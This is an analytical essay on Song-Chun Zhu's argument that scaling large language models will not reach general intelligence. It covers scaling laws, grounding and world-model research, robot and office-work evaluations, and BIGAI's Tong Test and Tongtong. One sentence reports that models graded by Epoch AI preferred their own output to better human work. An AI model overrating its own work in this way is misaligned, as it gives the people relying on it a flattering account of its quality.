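# Song-Chun Zhu's case against large language models and scaling as a path to general intelligence

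## Who Song-Chun Zhu is and what he has said about large models

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯, Zhu Songchun in Chinese name order) is a computer scientist who founded and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He made his name in computer vision, the study of how machines can interpret images. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, he has been one of China's most persistent critics of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Zhu holds that these models will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, however big they get. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are spending heavily in the expectation that scaling up such models will lead to AGI.

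### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu grew up in Ezhou, in Hubei province, where his father kept a small grocery store. He studied computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China, won a full fellowship to Harvard and finished his doctorate there in 1996. His supervisor was David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had given up algebraic geometry to study vision. After Stanford and Ohio State, Zhu spent eighteen years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) (Thao and Ngo, 2025, *‘I have to do it’*). There he took a statistical approach, treating an image as evidence and computing the most probable account of the scene that produced it. This work won him the Marr Prize, one of the highest awards in computer vision, in 2003.

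Zhu's doubts about big data predate large language models, so they did not begin as a reaction to ChatGPT or come from studying it. In 2004 he co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town to build large image datasets for training and testing AI. He closed it by 2010, having decided that no amount of data would produce real intelligence through machine learning alone. His bet against data failed, at least initially. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won a competition on ImageNet, a huge image dataset developed by Fei-Fei Li, who had once attended a Lotus Hill workshop. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to Mumford.

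Zhu moved to Beijing in August 2020. According to Thao and Ngo, he had found it harder to get research money in the United States after an earlier grant from Huawei drew suspicion, and he told a friend that Beijing was giving him resources he could never get in America. He took professorships at Peking and Tsinghua universities. *Song-Chun Zhu*, by the journalist Yuan (2025), introduces him as dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and as a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the Chinese state on policy.

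These posts give him a stake in the argument. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a non-profit supported by the Beijing city government and the national ministries of science and education. Its July 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"), presents its method as an alternative to models that depend on massive data and enormous computing power. It also promotes a group of companies. One has raised more than 1 billion yuan, and another, which makes software for humanoid robots, values itself at 1.5 billion yuan before new investment. People close to Zhu told the Guardian that he had received several hundred million dollars in research funding in five years. If large models turn out to be enough, much of the case for that spending disappears. The American companies have a far larger stake in the opposite conclusion.

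### How developers train a large language model

Most of Zhu's objections are to the way large language models are trained. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69; if it was 5%, the loss is 3.0. The program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, then repeats the process with more text. After trillions of tokens, the network is very good at continuing text.

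The model is not yet much use as an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts rather than from text that someone else wrote. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The grader may be a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks a sum or runs code.

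Finally, developers can turn the model into an agent by placing it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model produces the next step.

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) describes large language models as statistical modelling that finds patterns in masses of text and generates responses from the previous tokens. Zhu gave a similar description in July 2026, when he told the Tencent Tech reporter 晓静 (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, that these models mainly process statistical associations in sequences of language. This description is accurate for the first stage of training but leaves out most of what happens in the later stages.

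### What a scaling law predicts

The belief that Zhu attacks, that bigger models will get there, has a respectable origin. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the average loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements, and α is about 0.076. The formula holds when neither training data nor computing power is the bottleneck, and Kaplan's group found similar curves for those two quantities. Later teams revised the numbers and the best balance between parameters and data, but kept the general pattern.

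Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the loss by 10^0.076, or about 1.19, which is a cut of roughly 16%. A loss of 2.5 would fall to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability on the right token would rise from about 8% to about 12%. On this formula, halving the loss takes around nine thousand times as many parameters.

The formula attracted companies because it let them forecast the result of a large training run from small ones. However, it forecasts only prediction error. The formula has no term for reasoning or general intelligence, and researchers have to test which abilities appear at which level of loss. Zhu told 晓静 that people describe the expansion of data, parameters and computing power as a sufficient condition for AGI, and that this logic is fundamentally flawed. He is right about the equation, which doesn't show that scaling is sufficient. But the better argument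 for scaling always drew on the track record as well, since models with lower loss have tended to be able to do more things.

### The crow and the parrot

Zhu set out his alternative in a long Chinese-language essay in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The essay centers on two birds of similar size. One, the parrot, can repeat a short sentence if it hears it often enough, but it cannot connect the words with objects, people or situations in the world. Zhu classed the chatbots of the day with the parrot.

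The crow is a wild bird filmed in a Japanese city. It has a nut too hard to crack, even by dropping it from the air. It discovers that passing cars will crush the nut, but eating in the middle of traffic could get it killed. So it watches a junction where cars sometimes stop at traffic lights, and works out how the lights, the crossing and the movement of cars and people depend on one another. It perches on a wire above the crossing, drops the nut, waits for a car to run over it, waits for the pedestrian light, then walks out and eats.

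Zhu noted that nobody had given the crow millions of labelled examples and that it could not make many fatal mistakes while learning. It may also have learned about traffic lights at one junction and applied the lesson at another. By his figures, its brain is less than 1% the size of a human brain and runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 watts for a human one. He concluded that a solution exists and that science has to find it.

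Zhu generalised from the two birds to two ways of combining data and tasks, which together shape any intelligent system. In what he called "big data, small task", engineers pick one narrow job, such as recognising faces, write a simple loss function for it and train the system on many examples. The system then does that job and little else. Zhu wanted the reverse, "small data, big task", in which an agent starts with basic drives and some grasp of cause and effect, and learns from having many different tasks.

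In a small 2015 demonstration, researchers in Zhu's laboratory showed a system one example of someone shovelling earth and then offered it various objects. It picked the shovel first and a brush second from a set of tools, and a pot first and a cup second from household objects. It also worked out where to hold the object and which part should touch the soil. One example was enough because the system reasoned about shapes, forces and effects, although its designers had supplied the framework for that reasoning.

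Zhu recognized that a similar point applies to the crow. In the same essay he asked whether evolution, which built the crow's brain over hundreds of millions of years, was itself a process of training on enormous data, and he granted that the idea had some merit. He answered by separating evolution, the growth of culture over millennia and the learning of one individual, and said that AI research usually concerns the last. Defenders of scaling can reply by comparing the resource-heavy first stage of training with evolution and culture, and the crow's afternoon of learning at the junction with what a finished model does when it is given a new problem. The crow is good evidence that a solution requiring few resources exists, but it doesn't help settle whether one requiring far more resources also exists.

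The phrase "small task" is also less apt now than it was in 2017. It described a face recogniser well. Predicting the next token is a single narrow objective too, but the text covers nearly every subject people write about, and one trained model can translate, summarise and write programs. By 2025 Zhu was applying the phrase to ChatGPT, and that use needs a justification that his earlier use did not.

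### His statements since ChatGPT

Zhu was saying by early 2023 that large language models would not lead naturally to AGI. The main occasions since then are these:

- July 2023: in *Brain in a Vat*, Ma and colleagues argued that large models handle words without any connection to the things the words stand for, and that a general intelligence must perform unlimited tasks, generate new ones, act from a value system and have a model of the world.
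- Early 2024: Zhu likened large models to climbing Everest and general intelligence to reaching the Moon.
- January 2025: around a forum at Peking University he told Yuan that general AI is more than big data, big computing power and large models, and that China should not confine itself to one route.
- 2025: in a book, *为机器立心* (*Giving Minds to Machines*), he again described large models as brains in a vat, able to talk but not to understand the world.
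- September 2025: the Guardian published a long profile by Chang Che, which brought Zhu's case for "small data, big task" to a wide readership outside China.
- 19 July 2026: at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had last attended in 2019, he gave an hour's speech presenting the AI boom as a story promoted by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington.
- 21 July 2026: Tencent Tech published its interview, in which he said that AI's real bottlenecks include cognitive architecture and values.

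Zhu's central claim has not changed over this period, as 晓静 also observes, and his criteria have not changed much. His four requirements from 2023 had become three by January 2025 (unlimited tasks, self-set tasks and decisions driven by values). He gave the same three in 2026 and still objected that large models lack a stable model of the world. Meanwhile, BIGAI has built these ideas into a virtual child called Tongtong and an evaluation standard called the Tong Test.

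The supporting evidence has changed more. In 2023 Ma and colleagues relied mainly on the models' failures. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved only about a fifth of the mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. It also did better in subjects that reward memory than in those that need reasoning, which the three authors attributed to cramming. They added that test scores should not be the final measure of ability, and in 2026 Zhu relies almost entirely on that point. He now says that models score very high on certain problems, but objects to people treating those scores as proof of general intelligence. This position is defensible but harder to test than the earlier one, because better scores no longer count against it.

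He also concedes more than his reputation suggests. In the Tencent interview he said that large models had made progress in generating language, in dialogue and in using tools, and that they are useful for chat, writing and help with code. He said that whether they have industrial value is a separate question from whether they lead to AGI. He had already allowed in the 2017 essay that parrot-like systems might work commercially in particular niches. The progress with tools is a more awkward admission for him, because the ability to use the means at hand to get something done was supposed to distinguish the crow from the parrot. Zhu replies that calling a few tools is still a long way from understanding the world, forming goals and completing open-ended tasks independently.

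## Whether large models understand, and whether scale can make them

Zhu argues that large models do not understand what they write, and that making them bigger will not change that. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect understanding to appear in a larger model. *Brain in a Vat*, a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, is still the fullest statement of the first claim.

### The argument from the vat

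The title comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1981 described a brain removed from its body, kept alive in nutrients and wired to a supercomputer. The computer sends it signals that give it the experience of eating, working and talking to people. Putnam argued that when this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the word "vat" does not refer to real vats, because nothing has ever connected the brain's use of the word to one. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a connection between a word and a thing grounding.

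Applied to large models, the argument runs as follows:

1. To understand a word, a speaker needs a connection between the word and the thing it stands for.
2. A model trained on text receives only words, and learns only how they go together with other words.
3. So the model does not understand its words, however fluently it uses them.

On this view, the reader supplies the understanding. Ma and colleagues cite Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which he made up as grammatical nonsense but in which people have since found philosophical meaning. They also borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's image of a merry-go-round on which symbols lead only to more symbols, as they would for someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) discusses the vat comparison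 in a passage on whether such models could be conscious.

The comparison with Putnam is weaker than it looks, because his brains have no contact with real vats, even indirectly, while large models learn mostly from text written by people who had handled cups and vats. Putnam held that he could refer to elms although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because other speakers linked his use of the word to experts who could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) apply this reasoning to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* and conclude that a model's words may refer to things in the same indirect way.

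Zhu wants more from a general intelligence than the ability to refer to things, since Putnam could refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. For this stronger requirement, Ma and colleagues draw on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that people who know but do not act do not yet know. They call their version the unity of knowing and acting. A baby can't learn what a cup is from its shape alone, since bowls and dustbins are also small round containers. It has to drink from cups and feel their weight and the heat of what is in them. Researchers can test this version of the argument. If understanding comes from acting, a system trained only on text should do badly at tasks that require knowing what actions do.

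### What the 2023 experiments can show

In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues started a conversation between two sessions of GPT-4 with the remark that it was hot that day. The sessions exchanged advice about sunscreen and ice cream, then began thanking each other, and were still doing so several rounds later. Ma and colleagues took the loop as a sign that GPT-4 lacked grounding. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, and neither session had a task to complete. People whose words are grounded also run out of things to say about the weather. To tell these explanations apart, the experiment needed a comparison, such as the same two sessions with a problem to solve.

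A better experiment, from a paper Zhu co-authored, used logic puzzles about family relations. The researchers replaced the words for the relations with meaningless codes and left the logic unchanged. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its score on deduction fell from 86% to 71%, where guessing would get 50%. On induction, which means working out a rule from examples, it fell from 54% to 9%, where guessing would get about 4%. Ma and colleagues describe the result as a drop almost to chance, which is fair for induction but not for deduction.

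The result is also odd evidence for them to rely on. It does show that GPT-4 was not applying logic in the abstract. But a system that only manipulates meaningless symbols should do equally well with either set, and GPT-4 did much better when the words meant something. Zhu could answer that familiar words merely bring more statistical associations, and the experiment can't rule that out.

The evidence closest to Wang Yangming's idea comes from a game that the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel devised for children. A machine lights up and makes a sound when someone puts a "blicket" on it, and the child has to find out which objects are blickets. Children who try informative combinations do better than those who only watch, especially at predicting what would happen if someone added or removed an object. Zhu and others built a computer version, in which language models did no better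 than players choosing at random. This is a good test of the argument, because the internet contained little about blickets for models to memorise and players have to choose their own experiments. But the models were early ones, and their failure does not show that their basic design was to blame.

### Mathematics, from cramming to new proofs

Much of the 2023 paper is about exams. On AGIEval, a collection of 20 tasks taken mainly from entrance and professional tests, GPT-4 averaged 61.3% at best. The average human test-taker scored 67% and the top performers 91%. The average hides a wide spread (these are GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its steps):

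| Test | GPT-4 | Average human |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese college entrance exam, English | 93.1 | 69 |
| Chinese college entrance exam, history | 78.2 | 64 |
| American SAT, mathematics | 89.6 | 66 |
| Chinese college entrance exam, physics | 54.5 | 71 |
| Chinese college entrance exam, mathematics (fill in the answer) | 16.1 | 73 |

The three authors' explanation, cramming, fits most of the table, including the high SAT score, since SAT practice material is widely available. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4's score on SAT mathematics rose from 71.8% to 89.6% when the model wrote out its steps. A model that had memorised the answers would not need to write out the steps, so weak reasoning explains these results better than no reasoning.

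The authors' best example is a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for every function f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that for each x exactly one y satisfies

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2

GPT-4 gave the correct answer, f(x) = 1/x, which is not hard to guess, but its proof was invalid. It claimed that the left side must equal 2, since otherwise y could increase slightly without breaking the inequality. This holds only if f is continuous, which is not given. GPT-4 then asserted, without a valid reason, that the y corresponding to each x is x itself.

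That last claim is true, and a good student can prove it in a few lines. Suppose the y belonging to x is a different number. Then x does not satisfy the inequality when paired with itself, so 2x·f(x) > 2 and f(x) > 1/x. By symmetry, f(y) > 1/y. The left side of the inequality is then greater than x/y + y/x, which is at least 2, a contradiction. GPT-4's answer looked like a proof but gave no argument for the difficult step, as Zhu's account of imitation would predict.

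Two years later the prediction failed. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems with written proofs, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems resemble earlier ones, but models now also solve open research problems, which have no existing answer to memorise. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links that connects a whole network with the smallest total weight. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog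 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

In July 2026, two months after the Erdős result, Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, still told the World AI Conference that a large language model is essentially a statistical pattern-matching tool, with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. His claim that these models do not reason is no longer tenable. His point about grounding holds up better, because mathematics is the subject that least needs words to refer to physical things, and a mind with no contact with the physical world could still excel at it.

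### Whether text can carry a model of the world

The best-known reply to the charge that large language models only do statistics is that good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, calls text a projection of the world and argues that to predict it well, a network has to learn something about the process that produced it, which includes people and events in the world. His former teacher Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, adds that a model can't reliably predict even the first word of an answer without understanding the question. When someone asked GPT-4 how a compost heap resembles an atomic bomb, it replied that a hotter heap produces heat faster, much as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton takes this as evidence that the model had understood the idea of a chain reaction.

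Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), a linguist at the University of Macau, collects these remarks in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?") and adds his own argument. He took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" in a large collection of Chinese texts and found that 33 of them were enough to show what tables consist of, what shapes they come in, what people do at them, and that hitting your head on one raises a lump. He suggests that with thousands of sentences, a model could approach everything people know about tables. He compares large models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall but still form a rough picture of what casts them. He thinks this picture, though possibly distorted, is good enough for large models to lead to general intelligence.

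He makes the same case about hunger, which no language model has ever felt. A model can learn from text that hunger follows from not eating, makes people tremble and can kill them, just as a person blind from birth can learn that grass is green. In a companion paper, *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉?* (2025) ("Is ChatGPT a stochastic parrot?"), he tested ChatGPT on ambiguous and deeply nested sentences and drew a more careful distinction, concluding that it grasps a sentence's linguistic meaning but may miss its emotional and bodily meaning. This is close to what Zhu says about cups. He and Zhu differ mainly over how much general intelligence depends on emotional and bodily meaning.

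In the remarks that Yuan Yulin quotes, Hinton and Sutskever are answering the general complaint that models are only statistics. Yuan Yulin argues against the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. None of these replies is to Zhu, but they still apply to his second premise, that text teaches a model only about words. Specialists have long disagreed about this. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-technology researchers, which Yuan Yulin cites, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language.

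The 33 sentences show that text contains knowledge about tables, but not that a model extracts it. Perfect prediction might require a model of the world, but real models predict imperfectly and may rely on shortcuts. To settle this, researchers have to look inside the network, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. They could then work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

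*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar finding in a commercial model. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal features representing Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features representing California, the model answered Sacramento.

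Some of these world models are flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. Networks trained on sequences can therefore learn more than which symbol tends to follow which, but good performance can hide gaps in what they learn, so Yuan Yulin's image of a cave describes them better than Zhu's image of a vat.

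### Whether design sets a ceiling

Zhu also argues that no amount of scaling up will make large models understand. According to Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, his reasons are that nobody can interpret how the models work, that they may leak data, that they have no cognitive architecture (an overall design for perceiving, remembering, planning and acting), and that they lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

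Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Leaking data is a product defect and has little to do with how intelligent the product can become. Nobody can fully interpret a human brain either. The lack of mathematical reasoning would have been a serious obstacle if it had lasted. The remaining reason is the missing cognitive architecture. Unless Zhu names something that this architecture makes possible and that a large network cannot learn to do for itself, he is only pointing out that large models don't have the design he prefers.

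Zhu uses two comparisons to argue that scaling has a ceiling. He likens it to climbing Everest to reach the Moon, where every step gains height but none helps, because the trip takes a rocket. He also likens it to a student hoarding exam papers, who gets better at familiar questions without learning to handle new ones. The Everest comparison isn't evidence, because it works only if we already know that scaling can't lead to general intelligence. The exam-paper comparison implies that models won't learn to handle new problems, and the 2026 proofs count heavily against that.

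The 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues cites a little direct evidence about size: experiments in which misleading cues fooled larger models more than smaller ones, and a set of eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. But when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested still larger models on those tasks, the decline reversed on six of them, which makes it poor evidence for a ceiling.

Zhu is attacking the view that scale alone is enough, though it is not clear that anyone holds it. In his 2026 speech he complained that people first said they needed a million graphics chips and then ten million. Sutskever has come close to the view. Yuan Yulin reports that Sutskever suggested a good enough predictor could work out, from data on how ordinary people act, how someone of extraordinary insight would act, even if no such person exists. Sutskever therefore thought that predicting the next token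 might lead to AGI and beyond. By November 2025 he was more doubtful, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything and that the field was returning to an age of research.

The leading developers had already stopped relying on size alone. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had found that letting his poker program compute for 20 seconds on each hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times bigger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Developers have since let models use tools and take long sequences of actions.

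Zhu can reasonably claim that this proves his narrower point, that predicting more text with a bigger network was not enough. Part of what developers added was trial and error with feedback, which at least resembles knowing through acting. But they added it to the same kind of network that was supposed to have reached its limit, and the network kept improving. Zhu has a good argument against scaling up the training methods of 2023, but it doesn't apply to large models in general, because developers can also change how they train them.

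### Robots and open-ended work

If understanding requires a body, large models should do worst when they have to control one. Earlier models fit this prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that these models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. The models could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained for movement, so their success depended partly on the controller.

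Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test in which models control a simulated humanoid across ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The design is close to what Ma and colleagues asked for, since the model has to act, record what it learned from a few attempts and apply it somewhere new.

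Real objects are harder for models to handle than simulated ones. The robotics company XDOF has models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, though the robots are still slow and most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

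Zhu can rightly point out that developers now train these models on images as well, so they are no longer the text-only models he argued against. His 2023 diagnosis was therefore partly right, but the remedy did not require a new kind of machine. The models still fail far too often for anyone to say that they handle the physical world as a person does, though their failure rates are falling too quickly to suggest that they have reached a limit.

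The best recent evidence for Zhu's case comes from office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Zhu's comparison of a model to a student with the exam papers fits these results better than it fits results in mathematics, where a model can check its answer.

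Epoch's results also support his complaint about test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the group's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points behind Fable, so standard benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in the quality of the work. But a gap that size between two large language models also suggests that developers can improve judgement without abandoning this kind of model.

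## Whether general intelligence needs its own values and goals

Zhu also objects that large models depend on people to tell them what to do, which would be true even if they understood every word they wrote. He thinks a general intelligence needs a value system, a set of internal preferences that it uses to derive its own goals and judge what should be done.

### Zhu's criteria

Zhu gave Yuan three criteria in January 2025. A general intelligence must:

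- complete unlimited tasks, not just a set that someone defined in advance;
- find tasks for itself in whatever situation it is in, or "seeing what needs to be done" (眼里有活儿), a phrase Chinese speakers use to praise a worker who doesn't need telling;
- make its own decisions, with values driving them rather than data.

In 2023 Ma and colleagues listed a fourth requirement, a world model, which represents the things in the world and the physical laws and social norms that govern them. In their Lego analogy, the world model consists of the bricks and the ways they fit together. The value system sets the goal of building a castle, and tasks such as finding the next brick follow from that goal.

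They argue that the tasks must be "unlimited" because if an agent isn't generally intelligent when it can do N tasks, one more task won't make it so. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, makes the same argument. But this shows only that no exact number of tasks marks the start of general intelligence, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. The standard is also easy to meet. *The Tong Test* defines a task as a change from one set of states of the world to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. By that definition, a robot that can only slide a cup around a table can already do infinitely many tasks, because the cup can end up in infinitely many places. The variety of tasks matters more than the number, and large models are good at a wide variety of tasks, at least on a screen.

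The other two criteria conflate following instructions, choosing one's own goals and having good values. Peng and colleagues' own examples of a household robot show that these are different requirements. If a small child asks for sharp scissors, the robot needs good values to refuse, but it doesn't need to set itself a goal. If a baby is crying on the floor, the robot has to start a task without being told to. If someone tells it to clean up spilled coffee and there is a hundred-dollar bill beside the puddle, it only has to know that money isn't rubbish. An agent that sets its own goals could also choose terrible ones.

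### The CUV framework and the Tong Test

Zhu describes an agent by three components, which he calls the CUV framework:

- **C**, the cognitive architecture, is the overall design for thinking and acting that Zhu says large models lack.
- **U**, a set of "potential functions", represents its abilities: what it understands about the physical and social world and what it can do there.
- **V**, a set of "value functions" arranged in a hierarchy, supplies its motivation.

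In the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu treats AI systems as points in a space with three components, C, U and V, where V stands for value functions. Peng and colleagues use the term to mean preferences that last from one task to the next, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition. Zhu's value functions differ from those in reinforcement learning, which give the reward an agent can expect from a situation onward if it keeps behaving in a certain way.

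The framework describes agents but doesn't show that one kind is better than another. A large model also has an architecture, abilities and whatever preferences it acquired in training, so the framework can describe it too.

The Tong Test, named after the Chinese character for "general" (通), grades U and V. Peng and colleagues' design divides ability into five dimensions (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning), each with five levels based partly on infant developmental milestones. Clearing a table might need level 2 in vision and level 3 in movement. An agent's level in each dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete. Value is a sixth dimension, also with five levels, which run from physical survival through emotional and social values to the good of the group.

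To grade values, the testers put the agent in a scene without giving it a goal and watch what it does. If a cup is on the edge of a table and the agent moves it somewhere safer, that counts as valuing safety. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent notices what needs doing, but it is less reliable as a test of values, because an agent that leaves the cup alone may not care or may not have seen it. The levels also contain a moral judgement, because a selfish agent would score badly on value however general its abilities were. BIGAI's *General Testing* reports that the institute now has separate tests for how well an agent chooses its own tasks and how stable its values are, which deals with part of the problem.

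Since the test does not grade C, a large model could in principle pass it, whatever Zhu thinks of its architecture.

### An agent in an untidy room

Suppose an agent enters a room where a picture hangs crooked and someone has spilled milk, and nobody tells it to do anything. BIGAI's virtual child, Tongtong, is designed to work through what Peng and colleagues call a chain from values through causality to behaviour:

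1. It perceives the objects and their changeable properties, such as whether the picture is straight.
2. Its value functions compare the scene with what it prefers. If it likes tidiness, the crooked picture counts against the scene.
3. That gap becomes a task: get the picture from crooked to straight.
4. Its knowledge of cause and effect limits the possible plans. If the picture is out of reach, it needs something to stand on.
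5. It carries out the plan.

At an exhibition, Tongtong straightened a crooked picture without being asked, found a stool if the picture was too high, and fetched a towel to wipe up spilled milk, according to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. It did this "when programmed to like things tidy", so its developers had chosen the value that led it to choose these tasks.

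A large language model in the same room does nothing until software sends it an input. If the software sends camera images with no task, the model will probably describe the room or offer to help, because its training rewarded that sort of answer. If the software also sends a standing instruction to keep the home clean and safe, that instruction fills the role of V, and the model can look for things that are out of place, pick one and issue commands to deal with it.

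Researchers at BIGAI have built something very close to this, though Zhu was not one of them. Chunhui Zhang, Yuxuan Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, gave a household agent seven values, among them stewardship (looking after the home), pleasure and achievement. Each agent has a set of weights, w, for how much it cares about each value, and its aim is to maximise

total value gain = Σ w · ΔV

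where ΔV lists how much each action adds to each value, and the sum runs over all its actions. To take invented numbers, suppose that tidying adds 5 to stewardship and playing a game adds 6 to pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.7 for stewardship and 0.3 for pleasure gets 3.5 from tidying and 1.8 from the game, so it tidies. If the weights are the other way round, it gets 1.5 and 4.2, and plays.

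The agent uses a language model to weigh up these values and propose a list of goals. A second call to a language model criticises the list, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. The team compared the agent with four simpler ones, also built on language models and given the same descriptions of the values, in ten combinations of personality and starting condition. The new agent's value gain was 17.1, compared with 7.6 to 11.9 for the others, and it did a wider range of things. But the simpler agents' behaviour matched their assigned values about as well, scoring 0.75 to 0.81 against the new agent's 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the critic, the new agent's value gain fell to 12.4, so most of its advantage over the best simpler agent came from having a language model check its goals.

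A language model also did the scoring, although human judges largely agreed with it about which behaviour was better. The result is still awkward for Zhu, because his own institute's researchers used a large language model for the component that reasons about competing values. They added the older technology because language models make mistakes about which physical actions are possible.

### The evidence for Tongtong

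Zhu's 2025 conference abstract put Tongtong at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. BIGAI released version 3.0 in March 2026. In a speech that June, Zhu said Tongtong had improved in eight kinds of ability, including reasoning, movement and social intelligence, and had reached the level of a five- or six-year-old. Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already described it as a six-year-old by 2025. These ages may be consistent if Tongtong improved quickly during 2025, but they come from Zhu's institutions, and the 2025 figure is based on the Tong Test, which his team designed.

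There appears to be no independent evaluation of Tongtong. The best-known article about it outside China is "AI gets a mind of its own", a feature that the journal *Science* published on 28 March 2025, which called Tongtong the world's first AGI agent. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* reports a Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough") reprints the feature in Chinese and English. The Chinese version ends with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article. The feature was therefore sponsored content, and neither the journal's reporters nor its peer reviewers vouched for the claim.

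BIGAI could supply better evidence. Its *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* ranks AI systems on eight household tasks based on what young children do, including tidying rooms, packing a suitcase and choosing presents. The five leading entries are all large models from 2025, and the highest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 24.5 out of 100. A system with the abilities of a five-year-old should easily beat that score, but Tongtong is not among the top five.

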